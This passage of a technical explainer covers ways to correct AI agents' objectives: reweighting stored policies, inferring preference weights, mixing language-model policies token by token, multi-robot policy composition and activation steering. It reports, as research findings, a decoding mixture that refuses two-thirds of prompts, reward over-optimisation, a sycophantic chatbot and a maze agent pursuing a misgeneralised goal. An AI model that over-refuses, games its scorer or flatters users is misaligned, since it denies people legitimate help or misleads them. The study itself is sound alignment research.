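A complete set can still become impractically large, because the number of policies often grows exponentially with the number of features. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, reduce the number by learning an additional policy that chooses which weights to feed into the improvement rule in each situation. A courier robot could then act as if only speed mattered on flat ground and only care mattered on steps, while its overall objective stayed the same. They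 prove that the library their method finds is no larger than the convex coverage set and still allows optimal behaviour for every *w*.

In a simulation of a mining cart with three reward features, this approach came close to the optimum with two or three stored policies. The researchers also tested a robot arm that places a block at one of several locations, with two to eight features. The new method outperformed the 2022 one by a wider margin as the number of features grew, even though half of its training went to learning how to choose the weights. The stored policies can also share one network if the network takes a description of the policy as an extra input. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls this universal successor features.

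All this work has to happen before anyone needs a correction, so the approach suits a company that expects its priorities to change and knows roughly which features will matter. A developer who has trained a single policy and then discovers a fault has no library to reweight.

### Estimating the weights from people

Operators rarely know the right weights, but they can often judge what the robot did. If they score its routes, engineers can find *w* by ordinary regression, choosing the weights that minimise the average squared difference between φ · *w* and the scores. Two scores were enough for the robot because it had two features and the routes had different ratios of parcels delivered to parcels broken. If the second route had delivered 5 parcels and broken 2, exactly half the fast route's totals, its score would have added no information. Engineers should therefore ask for scores on routes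 that trade the features off differently.

People often find it easier to say which of two outcomes they prefer. An operator who prefers the careful route to the fast one implies that 7*w*₁ + *w*₂ > 10*w*₁ + 4*w*₂, which simplifies to *w*₂ < −*w*₁. A breakage must therefore cost more than a delivery earns, but this comparison doesn't show how much more. Further comparisons narrow the range. People are also inconsistent, so a common approach assumes that they prefer outcome A to outcome B with probability

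1 / (1 + e^(−*w* · (Φ_A − Φ_B))),

where Φ is the feature total of each outcome, and then finds the weights that make the observed choices most likely. An operator with weights of (1, −2) would prefer the careful route about 95% of the time.

With a physical robot, a person can also push the arm while it moves. If the robot was about to drop a box and someone guides it down gently, the robot can compare the features of its planned movement with those of the corrected one and adjust its weights by

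*w* ← *w* + α(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose both movements deliver the parcel but only the planned one breaks it. The difference is then (0, −1), and with α at 0.5 the weight on breakage moves from −0.5 to −1. A push usually changes several features at once, though. If lowering the box also takes longer and the reward counts time, the robot will conclude that the person minds delay less than it thought, which may be wrong.

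Demonstrations show the preferred behaviour without anyone having to rate it. In *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the agent first learns policies for many different weights from recorded data. Given a few demonstrations, it then looks for the weights whose policy would probably have taken the demonstrated actions and whose forecasts fit the recorded rewards. The policies stay fixed. In simulated robot tasks with two conflicting objectives, the inferred weights closely followed the real ones, and the agents performed about as well as agents given the real weights.

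The researchers also tried training a policy to imitate the recorded data and then fine-tuning it on the demonstrations. The resulting policies stayed close to the original one, whatever the demonstrations showed. A few examples seem enough to identify a trade-off among policies that an agent has already learned, but not to teach it a new one by simple imitation.

Lin and colleagues add a precaution for safety costs such as breakage. Their method produces a probability distribution over the weights, and for a safety cost it uses the average of the highest values in that distribution rather than the overall average. If the robot's estimate of the breakage penalty has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging only the upper half of the distribution gives a penalty of about 2.4. More demonstrations make the distribution narrower, which reduces the extra caution. In their tests,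 more cautious settings reduced violations of the safety limits.

Inferred weights can still be wrong. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, trained one network to act well for any linear weighting of its objectives, then had it infer each task's weights from the overall reward alone. In one test, the agent moved through a branching tree to reach fruits containing different amounts of six nutrients. After 15 episodes, it put 0.96 of the weight on protein when only protein counted, and 0.75 on vitamins when only vitamins counted.

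The agent did less well in five versions of the video game Super Mario Bros., each of which rewarded only one thing. After 100 episodes, it put the largest weight on the wrong feature in two of them. When the game rewarded only defeating enemies, for example, the agent gave coins 0.39 of the weight and enemies 0.23. Such errors may matter little if collecting coins and defeating enemies require similar play, but they could matter a great deal on a new level where the two conflict.

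*Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent continuously estimate people's preferences from their reactions. The agent first learns a set of policies that covers the trade-offs people might want. It starts with a default policy for a new user or a remembered choice for a familiar one. After each interaction, it reads the user's expression or tone of voice, works out which objective has gone wrong, and selects another policy. It can move to a neighbouring policy each time, which looks steadier to the user but takes longer to make a large change. The paper notes that this update isn't strictly learning, since the policies are fixed.

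The proposal means users don't have to fill in ratings, but it relies on the agent to judge its own faults. The agent could misread a customer's frown, which may be about the rain, and the paper acknowledges that self-review could hide problems. The method can also correct the robot only after it has done something wrong, and choosing a better policy next time doesn't repair the wine glasses. The paper therefore suggests that the agent should explain its changes and make amends where possible. It reports no experiments, so it is unclear how reliably an agent could infer the right trade-off from a person's face.

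### Objectives that no weights can express

Re-estimating the weights can't make up for a missing feature, such as whether the robot blocked a wheelchair ramp, and trying to do so can damage weights that were right. Suppose the operator scores three routes. The fast one gets 2, the careful one gets 5, and a second careful route with the same deliveries and breakages gets 0 because the robot blocked a ramp. Regression has to give both careful routes the same score, 2.5, which yields weights of about 0.44 per delivery and −0.61 per breakage. A breakage now cancels only 1.4 deliveries instead of 2, so the low score for blocking the ramp has made the robot more tolerant of broken parcels.

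A large error that remains after fitting is therefore another sign of a missing feature, provided that the operator scores consistently.

An agent can learn some features from data. In the four-room experiment, one version of Barreto and colleagues' agent learned its features from the first 20 tasks and still outperformed the two agents without successor features. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) infers the features, the successor features and each demonstrator's weights from behaviour, without any rewards. It assumes that every demonstrator acts roughly optimally for some unknown weights, and looks for shared features that would explain all of the behaviour. A self-driving car might learn this way from the drivers around it. But if no courier in the recordings passed a ramp, their behaviour would contain no evidence about ramps.

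Some objectives depend on the right features but aren't a weighted sum of them. Suppose the company wants at least eight deliveries per route and, subject to that, as few breakages as possible. Besides the fast and careful policies, the robot has a medium one that delivers 8 parcels and breaks 3, and it must keep to one policy for the whole route. The company wants the medium policy, but no weights select it. If the penalty for a breakage is less than the value of two deliveries, the fast policy scores higher than the medium one, and if the penalty is more than the value of half a delivery, the careful policy does. Every possible penalty meets at least one of these conditions. Yang and colleagues illustrate the general case, in which linear weights cannot select a policy that lies in a dent in the curve of best available trade-offs.

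*Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the method to some non-linear objectives by storing how often each combination of features will occur, instead of only the total of each feature. An agent can then re-evaluate its policies for any reward that depends only on the features of a single step, such as one that penalises breaking a parcel more heavily if a customer is watching. The extension doesn't cover a minimum number of deliveries per route, because that depends on the total.

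The 2025 method for building libraries also covers any task whose best policy switches between policies that are each optimal for some linear weights. In a grid world, its agent learned a non-linear objective, which was to collect every item of one type before touching any of another. It learned this faster than a rival method did, while an agent that started from scratch failed. However, the agent needed new training to learn when to switch, so the correction was no longer immediate.

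Language models usually lack the stored forecasts that make immediate corrections possible. A developer can change how much each reward signal counts, as OpenAI did before it withdrew the GPT-4o update, but the change affects the model only through further training.

### How far one weight reaches

With successor features, changing one weight changes only one stored number, but it also changes the value of every action that might lead to a breakage, so it can change the agent's behaviour a lot. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between two kinds of agent. If the reward changes in one place, an agent that plans with a model of the world needs to update only that part of its model, while an agent that stores total expected rewards has to update them everywhere that leads to that place.

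The robot's behaviour changes only where the new weight reverses a choice. Suppose one option brings Δ*d* more deliveries and Δ*b* more breakages than another. The robot is indifferent between them when the penalty per breakage, measured in deliveries, is Δ*d*/Δ*b*. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 therefore reverses only the choices for which this ratio lies between 0.5 and 2. Between the whole fast and careful routes the ratio is 3/3 = 1, so the robot switches to the careful route. On the steps alone it is 1/3, so going carefully was already better. On the easy leg neither option breaks anything, so no penalty would slow the robot down.

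How local the correction is therefore depends on how many choices change when the weight moves from its old value to its new one, and on whether the company wanted all of them to change. If the operator was thinking of wine glasses, the robot may also slow down for cheap mugs, because both count as broken parcels. Adjusting a single penalty can't separate the two, so the designers would have to split the feature, with one weight for glassware and another for everything else, and the robot would have to learn to forecast each kind of breakage separately.

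Engineers can check much of this before the robot leaves the depot. For each recorded situation, they can use the stored forecasts to compute the best action under the old weights and under the new ones, then inspect the cases where the actions differ. The check is less reliable where the forecasts are poor, as they may be in situations the robot has rarely encountered.

Retention is easier because re-estimating the weights doesn't change the stored policies, so the robot keeps its skills. Restoring the old weights also restores the old behaviour exactly, unless the robot has trained further in the meantime.

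## Combining policies the agent already has

Engineers can combine several language models by mixing the probabilities each model assigns to every possible next token. This works without successor features for comparing policies, which language models rarely have. Suppose the courier company has two fine-tuned versions of its chatbot, the first trained to give accurate answers and the second to give short ones. If customers complain about rambling answers, the company can give the second version more weight without training anything.

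The simplest way to combine policies is to take a weighted average of their probabilities. A weighted geometric mean instead raises each policy's probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to 1. The two methods differ most when the policies disagree. Suppose a customer asks how to open a neighbour's parcel locker, and the chatbot can either explain or decline. A policy trained for helpfulness gives the explanation a probability of 0.9, while one trained for harmlessness gives it 0.001. With equal weights, the ordinary average is 0.45, but the geometric mean is only about 0.09. With the geometric mean, a single policy can nearly rule out a reply by giving it a very low probability.

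### Why the geometric mean

Developers usually fine-tune a language model to earn a high reward without departing too far from a reference model, often the model as it was before this training. If *R*(*y*) is the reward for response *y*, the policy π should maximise

*J*(π) = E[*R*(*y*)] − β E[log(π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*))],

where both averages are over responses drawn from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average multiplied by β is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

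The best policy under this objective is

π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) e^(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for *R*(*y*) and substitute the result into *J*. This gives

*J*(π) = β log *Z* − β E[log(π(*y*) / π\*(*y*))].

The remaining average is the KL divergence of π from π\*, which is never negative, so *J* is highest when π equals π\*.

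Now suppose each specialist policy π*ᵢ* is optimal for its own reward *Rᵢ*. If the weights add up to 1, the geometric mean of the specialists is proportional to

π₁^*w*₁ × π₂^*w*₂ × … ∝ π_ref e^((*w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + …)/β).

This combined policy is the best one for the weighted sum of the rewards. *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) uses it as the target for mixing language models. With ideal specialists, a developer could change the weights and get the same policy that retraining on the new reward would produce.

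The result requires all the specialists to share the same reference model and the same β. If one specialist trained with β = 0.1 and another with β = 0.2, the exponent becomes *w*₁*R*₁/0.1 + *w*₂*R*₂/0.2, so equal weights make *R*₁ count twice as much as *R*₂.

The specialists must also be optimal, because small errors in them can cause a large error in the mixture. Suppose ideal training would make one specialist give reply A 99% of the time, reply B 1%, and reply C one time in a million, and would make the other do the same with A and B swapped. Their geometric mean with equal weights would almost never produce C. Now suppose the trained specialists instead both give C 1% of the time, and the first gives B, and the second A, only one time in a million. Each is still almost perfect on its own, since its errors concern replies it rarely gives. But the mixture now produces C 83% of the time,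 because C is the only reply that neither specialist almost excludes. Kurennoy and colleagues use a case like this to prove that small errors in the separate specialists do not, in general, limit the error in their mixture.

### Mixing one token at a time

Computing the geometric mean over whole responses would require adding up a term for every response the models could write. Practical systems instead take the geometric mean of the models' next-token probabilities, rescale it, draw a token, and repeat. Multi-objective decoding (MOD) mixes several fine-tuned models this way.

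Running several full models for every token takes a lot of compute. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, reduce the compute needed by training one shared network with a separate output layer for each objective. The shared network runs once per token, and the user sets a weight for each output layer. They report that, in tests on mathematics, human values and tutoring, changing these weights shifted behaviour towards the chosen objective with limited interference between objectives.

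Small models can also guide a large one whose parameters stay frozen. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, describe a family of methods called emulated fine-tuning, which compares a model before and after fine-tuning and applies the difference to another model. In its simplest form, the probability of a candidate token *v* is

π(*v*) ∝ π_main(*v*) × π_after(*v*) / π_before(*v*).

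If fine-tuning halved the small model's probability for an insult, the large model's probability for it also halves, before rescaling. By the formula for π\*, the logarithm of the ratio between the small model's probabilities after and before fine-tuning equals the reward divided by β, apart from a constant.

Reward models, which are networks trained to score text, can replace the small specialists. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use several reward models to score the 50 most likely next tokens, then raise the frozen model's probabilities for tokens with high scores. At each token, they solve a game to set how much each objective contributes. An objective's payoff is higher when the tokens it rates highly are more likely, and lower the more influence it uses. Its contribution can therefore be anything from zero to its full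 weighted score, whereas a simple weighted sum would always add the full score.

Reward models of 7 billion parameters guided Alpaca-65B, about nine times their size, through trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness. The method reached a hypervolume, a single measure of the quality and range of these trade-offs, of 356, compared with 262 for a method that combines the models' outputs linearly. In a test with three objectives and a smaller main model, the scores were much closer, at 7.26 and 7.17. In the two-objective test, the same reward models assigned the initial rewards and graded the final responses, so a method that exploited their errors could also have scored well.

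### The error this causes

Taking the geometric mean of policies token by token, and normalizing at each step, doesn't generally give their normalized geometric mean over whole responses. Suppose two policies each write two tokens, and both give *a* and *b* a probability of 0.5 as the first token. After *a*, one policy gives *x* a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, with the rest going to *y*. After *b*, both policies give *x* and *y* 0.5 each. With equal weights, mixing token by token gives each of the four possible responses a probability of 0.25. Mixing over whole responses gives 0.1875 to each response that starts with *a* and 0.3125 to each that starts with *b*.

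| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Geometric mean | Rescaled | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a x* | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| *a y* | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| *b x* | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| *b y* | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

The correct mixture gives more probability to openings after which the policies agree, so it starts with *a* with probability only 0.1875 + 0.1875 = 0.375. Token-by-token mixing starts with *a* with probability 0.5, because the policies agree about the first token and their probabilities for it don't show that they will disagree after *a*. In a chatbot, *a* might open an answer that one policy would finish with a long explanation and the other with a single line, while *b* opens an answer that both would finish alike.

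The system can calculate what it needs for a correction as it writes. After *a*, the geometric means for *x* and *y* are √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 each, so they add up to 0.6 before rescaling. After *b*, they add up to 1. The product of these totals along a response is a number ρ, which is smaller when the policies disagreed more. The correct probability of a response is proportional to its token-by-token probability times ρ. This gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for *a* and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for *b*, so the correct probability of *a* is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

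### Correcting it with extra responses

Kurennoy and colleagues compare two ways of using ρ. Both generate several complete responses by token-by-token mixing and return one of them. Importance resampling picks a response at random with probability proportional to its ρ. Metropolis–Hastings goes through the responses in order and keeps one at a time. It replaces the current response with the next one if the next one's ρ is at least as high, and otherwise does so with probability ρ_new/ρ_current.

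In the example, Metropolis–Hastings always accepts a move from a response starting with *a* to one starting with *b*, and accepts the reverse move with probability 0.6. It returns a response starting with *a* 40% of the time when given two responses, and 38% when given three. Importance resampling returns one about 44% and 42% of the time, further from the correct 37.5%. The researchers prove that, for any number of responses, Metropolis–Hastings gets at least as close to the correct mixture as importance resampling does, under a broad family of distance measures that includes KL divergence.

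They also tested both methods with two versions of Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model, one trained for accuracy and the other for brevity. To measure the error exactly, they restricted the models to continuations of up to four tokens, starting halfway through answers to 50 school mathematics problems. With equal weights and two candidates, Metropolis–Hastings reduced the average KL divergence from the correct mixture by 96.8%, and importance resampling reduced it by 76.0%.

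The difference between the methods almost disappeared in full answers to 1,319 problems, where their accuracy differed by at most 0.14 percentage points with the most candidates. Either correction was still better than none. At equal weights, plain token-by-token mixing solved 88.9% of the problems with answers averaging 292 tokens, while Metropolis–Hastings with three candidates solved 90.1% with answers averaging 272 tokens. Using 17 candidates barely changed the accuracy but shortened the average answer to 264 tokens.

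These gains require more computation. Generating three candidates took 874 tokens per problem, and generating 17 took 4,956. A graphics processor can generate several candidates in parallel, so in a test of 16 problems, answering with three took only 16–20% longer than with one. A busy server might not have the spare capacity to do this. A majority vote among the 17 answers is 1.2 to 1.6 points more accurate, but it returns longer answers.

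A more faithful mixture can still produce lower-scoring responses. In a test with specialists for helpfulness and harmlessness, Metropolis–Hastings with 17 candidates made responses more harmless but less helpful than plain token-by-token mixing at the same weights. The weighted total of the two scores was lower at two of the three weightings, with no clear difference at the third. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees improvement only in the reward minus the penalty for departing from the reference model, and only if the specialists are optimal.

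Long responses are also a problem because a selection rule can only return a response that the system has generated. If a response contained 100 independent choices like the one between *a* and *b*, the researchers' formula for long responses implies that the system would need about 24 candidates just to reduce the error to roughly a half, where 1 means no overlap with the correct mixture. With 300 such choices, it would need about 13,000.

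### Imperfect reward models and mismatched scales

If a reward model slightly overrates apologies, a system that always picks the highest-scoring continuation may apologise at every opportunity. This is over-optimisation, where selecting for high scores favours outputs that the scorer mistakenly overrates. Token ratios have a similar weakness. If fine-tuning raised a nonsensical token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.0001, its ratio is 10, while a sensible token that went from 0.4 to 0.6 has a ratio of only 1.5.

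Berdoz and colleagues select the token with the highest ratio, but only among tokens whose probability under the fine-tuned model is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. Setting the fraction to one tenth excludes the nonsensical token. Across four models and six preference datasets, this method achieved a higher average reward than the four alternatives they tested, including ordinary decoding from the fine-tuned model.

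*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) addresses over-optimisation by comparing candidates with each other. A small model proposes seven next steps of a response, and three adapters (small sets of extra parameters attached to a frozen model) score each one for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The candidates then play a five-round tournament. A higher score gives a candidate a better chance of winning a match, but uncertainty about the scores moves the result towards a draw. The system then picks the next step at random, favouring candidates with good scores and tournament results.

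With the random draw, a tiny error in the reward model only slightly changes the probabilities of two nearly tied candidates, whereas it can change the winner if the highest score is always chosen. On 125 prompts designed to test harmlessness, the full matches gave an average toxicity score of 0.047, compared with 0.089 for a simpler tournament that ignored the adapters' scores and uncertainty when deciding matches. Karmakar and colleagues caution that some of this reduction may come from evasive answers to harmless questions.

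Their system also handles reward models that use different scales. If one scores candidates from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1, the first would almost entirely determine the choice under equal weights. An adapter's influence is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores. For a typical set of candidates, the standard deviations were 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. The researchers calculate that equal weights would give the three objectives about 52%, 39% and 9% of the influence.

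The remedy is to rescale each adapter's scores within the current set of candidates,

rescaled score = (score − average score) / standard deviation,

before applying the weights. In a test with 60 prompts and seven weightings, removing this step lowered the judged honesty of responses from 0.66 to 0.41 and their quality from 0.79 to 0.60, but left safety almost unchanged. This is the pattern the influence shares predict. But the change also removed the rescaling between the adapters' scores and the tournament results, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from mismatched adapters.

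Rescaling made the weights meaningful, but they still had little effect. When Karmakar and colleagues put all the weight on honesty, the honesty score was 0.649, lower than the 0.694 they got from two mixed weightings. Overall performance varied about as much across the weightings as it did for the unmodified model, which doesn't use the weights. One possible reason is that the same small model generates all seven candidate continuations, so the weights can only select among similar options.

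The system still had the best overall balance of quality, safety and honesty among the six methods tested, with a combined score of 0.797 compared with 0.750 for the unmodified model. Changing an adapter takes 0.05 milliseconds, but the system generates every answer slowly, at 2.13 tokens a second compared with 24.5 for the unmodified model and 8.08 for MOD.

### When a whole team changes policy

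A team of agents, such as a fleet of courier robots that share the same streets, can also recombine stored policies. When a single agent applies the improvement rule from successor features to its own library, it never does worse than any stored policy if the forecasts are exact. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, prove that this guarantee doesn't extend to a team whose members each apply the rule independently.

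Their proof uses an example that we can restate with two robots. Each robot takes a north or south route in the morning and again in the afternoon. If both take the same route in the morning, they spend the afternoon in the old town. Otherwise, they spend it at the harbour. Each robot's points depend only on where it is and which route it takes.

| | Robot 1, north | Robot 1, south | Robot 2, north | Robot 2, south |
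|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Afternoon in the old town | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Afternoon at the harbour | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

The better of the robots' two stored joint policies sends Robot 1 north and Robot 2 south in the morning, then sends both north at the harbour. It earns 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287 points, while the other earns 213.

Now each robot chooses for itself, using forecasts that assume its teammate follows a stored policy. Robot 1 expects Robot 2 to go south, so it forecasts 33 + 101 = 134 points for going north and 48 + 36 = 84 for going south, and it goes north. Robot 2 expects Robot 1 to go north, so it forecasts 56 + 119 = 175 points for going north and 94 + 59 = 153 for going south, and it also goes north.

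Both robots end up in the old town, where they choose the best remaining routes and finish with 33 + 56 + 60 + 119 = 268 points, fewer than the 287 they would have earned by keeping the stored policy unchanged. Robot 1 gets 93 points instead of the 134 it forecast, because Robot 2 no longer behaves as Robot 1 assumed. A central planner that used the same library to choose both robots' actions together would have earned 321.

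The safe alternative is for the whole team to switch policies together. In each situation, the synchronised rule picks the stored joint policy with the highest forecast, and every agent plays its part in it. Because all the agents follow the policy the forecast was made for, the team does at least as well as under any stored policy. But the rule can't combine one robot's part in one policy with another robot's part in a different one. If one robot should hurry with newspapers while another carries laboratory glass carefully, the library must already contain a joint policy for that combination.

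Independent recombination is safe if neither an agent's rewards nor its future situations depend on what its teammates do. Zhao and Li tested both rules with two agents collecting resources in a small simulated grid. When the agents' best areas were far apart, independent recombination earned about 38 points and the synchronised rule about 23. When both agents were drawn to the same area, the independent score fell from 38.8 to 7.1 as the probability of a collision between agents heading for the same cell rose from 0 to 1, while the synchronised score stayed near 31.

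The synchronised rule can still fail if its forecasts leave something out, which is the missing-feature problem again. In the grid, collisions carried a penalty, but no reward feature recorded them. When the researchers added a joint policy to the library that sent both agents to the contested area, the rule overrated that policy and chose it. When collisions were certain, this lowered the score from 31.2 to 7.1, even though the better policies were still in the library.

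Zhao and Li therefore trained an additional network, the composer, to choose a stored policy for each agent. The forecasts it uses also account for the teammates' objectives. They tested it in a simulation of 196 traffic signals on a Manhattan street grid, where a queue at one junction can block the next. In one task, all the signals had the same weights for queues, waiting, pressure (a measure of congestion) and speed, while in the other each junction had its own weights.

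| Weights | Rule | Total reward | Trips completed | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Synchronised | 1,993 | 356 | 11.95 |
| Shared | Independent | 2,009 | 368 | 10.35 |
| Shared | Composer | 2,165 | 518 | 6.60 |
| Different | Synchronised | 1,527 | 352 | 8.50 |
| Different | Independent | 1,515 | 337 | 8.57 |
| Different | Composer | 1,650 | 483 | 5.48 |

The composer completed far more trips and shortened the average wait. The two simple rules performed about equally well, so neither the danger of independent choice nor the rigidity of the synchronised rule made much difference here. The junctions' weights varied only between 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, which may be why a single joint policy served them all fairly well.

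The composer needs training before deployment (200 simulated episodes in this case), but it needs no further training when the objective changes within the range it trained for. It lacks the synchronised rule's guarantee. In one set of grid runs with a collision probability of 0.5, it scored 28.3 points, while the synchronised rule scored 31.3.

### Efficacy, locality and retention

Combining stored policies can change behaviour substantially if they differ in what needs correcting. When Kurennoy and colleagues reduced the weight on accuracy from 0.75 to 0.25 and gave the rest to brevity, plain token-by-token mixing shortened answers from 330 tokens to 260. But mixing two rude chatbots can't produce polite answers, because a correction needs at least one policy or reward model that distinguishes the wanted behaviour from the unwanted.

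Changing the weights affects the agent's behavior only where the policies disagree. If every policy gives the same probabilities for the next token, their geometric mean is the same whatever the weights. So if the company's two chatbots differ only in how they handle complaints, a new weighting won't change the answers to questions about opening hours.

Specialists usually differ in ways their developers didn't intend. In Kurennoy and colleagues' separate test of the two specialists, the one trained for brevity was about 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the one trained for accuracy. Giving the brevity specialist more weight in the mixture shortened the answers by about a fifth, but also lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 88.5%. Engineers can look for such side effects by comparing the old and new weights on recorded conversations, as they would with the robot's recorded situations.

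The stored policies keep their skills, as they do when only the reward weights change, but the mixture may not show those skills. In Karmakar and colleagues' comparison, MOD refused 66.6% of the prompts, while the unmodified model refused 29.9%. Customers who get a refusal can't benefit from the skills the separate models retain, so retention has to be measured on the mixture's own answers.

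## Steering the agent's activations while it runs

Steering needs only one model, unlike mixing policies, which takes several. Engineers add a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the activations at one point in the network each time it runs.

### Building a steering vector

Suppose the courier company's chatbot gives in to customers who are wrong about the delivery rules. The engineers collect pairs of examples that differ in this behaviour and as little else as possible, such as the same complaint followed by a reply that gives in and by one that politely corrects the customer. They run the model on each example and record its activations *h* at one layer, which is one of the successive stages of the network's computation. The steering vector is the difference between the averages:

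*v* = average *h* (giving in) − average *h* (correcting).

The subject and language of the conversations are the same on both sides, so their effects largely cancel. When the chatbot is running, the engineers replace *h* at that layer with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

and the later layers compute the reply from *h*′. A positive strength α should make the chatbot give in more often, and a negative one less often.

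Real layers have thousands of activations, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the average activations are (3, 1) for giving in and (1, 1) for correcting, then *v* is (2, 0). With α at −0.5, activations of (2.5, 4) become (1.5, 4). The second number stays the same because its average was the same for both kinds of reply.

Engineers still have to choose the layer and the strength, and they can easily overestimate how well steering works if they test many settings and report the best. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, avoids this by using separate data for each decision. For sycophancy, Raj computes the vector from 900 pairs of answers and uses another 300 to choose the layer where steering changes behaviour most in the two directions combined. Raj then uses questions from three tests of knowledge and reasoning to choose the strength with the largest effect on behaviour that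 keeps the loss of accuracy within a set limit. Both choices are then frozen and tested on new examples, with no second attempt if they fail.

The best layers were between a third and a little over halfway through three of the four models, but about two-thirds of the way through the fourth. Activations also differ in size between models, so the same α can be a small change in one and a large change in another. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of *h*. In the example above, the engineers added (−1, 0) to (2.5, 4), so the added vector was about a fifth as long as the original activation.

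### A maze agent with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest test of steering on an agent with a wrong goal. It examines one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, a network with 3.5 million parameters. The agent trained on 100,000 random mazes in which the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 block of squares, so the training rewarded heading for the corner as well as seeking the cheese.

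When the cheese could be anywhere, the same agent went to it in some mazes and towards the empty corner in others. The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the corner in a straight line, and from the decision square to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when each of these was short.

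The cheese seems to attract the agent more when it is close in a straight line, even if the path there is long. Omitting the straight-line distance reduced the accuracy of the predictions to 81.7%, about as much as omitting the number of steps did. An agent that only wanted to reach the cheese quickly would ignore the straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls.

### Redirecting the agent with one number

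About halfway through the network, 32,768 activations form 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. By looking at the grids, the researchers found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was.

Replacing these channels' activations with those from another maze changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the location of the cheese, but they also influence the agent in some other way.

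The researchers then set a single activation in one of the channels to 5.5, at the point on the grid that matched a square they had chosen. The agent often walked to that square and ignored the real cheese. To measure this across all squares, they removed the cheese and calculated the path probability,

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the agent takes each correct step along the shortest path to the square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. These are averages per step, so the small difference adds up. On a ten-step path, the chance of making every step correctly would be 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%, in the first case and 2.6% in the second. The agent can also arrive after a detour, which this measure doesn't count.

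The edits gave only partial control. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target, and the agent sometimes ignored the edited activation just as it sometimes ignored the cheese. Real cheese on a square also attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did. The network must therefore track the cheese through more than the 11 channels.

An engineer who finds one place where a network represents its goal can't assume it is the only one. If several parts of the courier robot's network tracked the quickest way to finish a delivery, suppressing one of them might make the robot gentler in most tests but leave it rushing whenever the others controlled its behavior.

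### Vectors that work in one direction

Mini and colleagues also built two steering vectors. They computed one, the cheese vector, by subtracting the agent's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect.

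The corner vector is the agent's activations for a maze altered so that its open squares reach further into the top-right corner, minus its activations for the original maze. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there.

Subtracting the cheese vector usually made the agent behave as if the cheese were not there. If the vector mainly carries the cheese's location, that would explain why adding it does nothing, since the network has already registered the cheese. The researchers suggest that the corner vector raises the priority of reaching the corner. This doesn't explain why subtracting the corner vector fails, but the pull towards the corner, like the pull of the cheese, may have several sources in the network.

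These asymmetries matter for correction because the designers wanted the agent to seek the cheese. The two operations that worked made it more likely to pursue the wrong goal. Adding the cheese vector and subtracting the corner vector should have corrected it, but they did nothing. The single-activation edit can send the agent somewhere useful, but someone has to choose the destination, so it is closer to directing the agent by hand than to correcting its objective.

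The cheese vector also failed in other mazes unless the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The replayed activations that sent a robot arm to an object's old location had the same limitation. A vector that encodes a place can't make an agent pursue or ignore an object wherever it appears.

### When the examples differ too late

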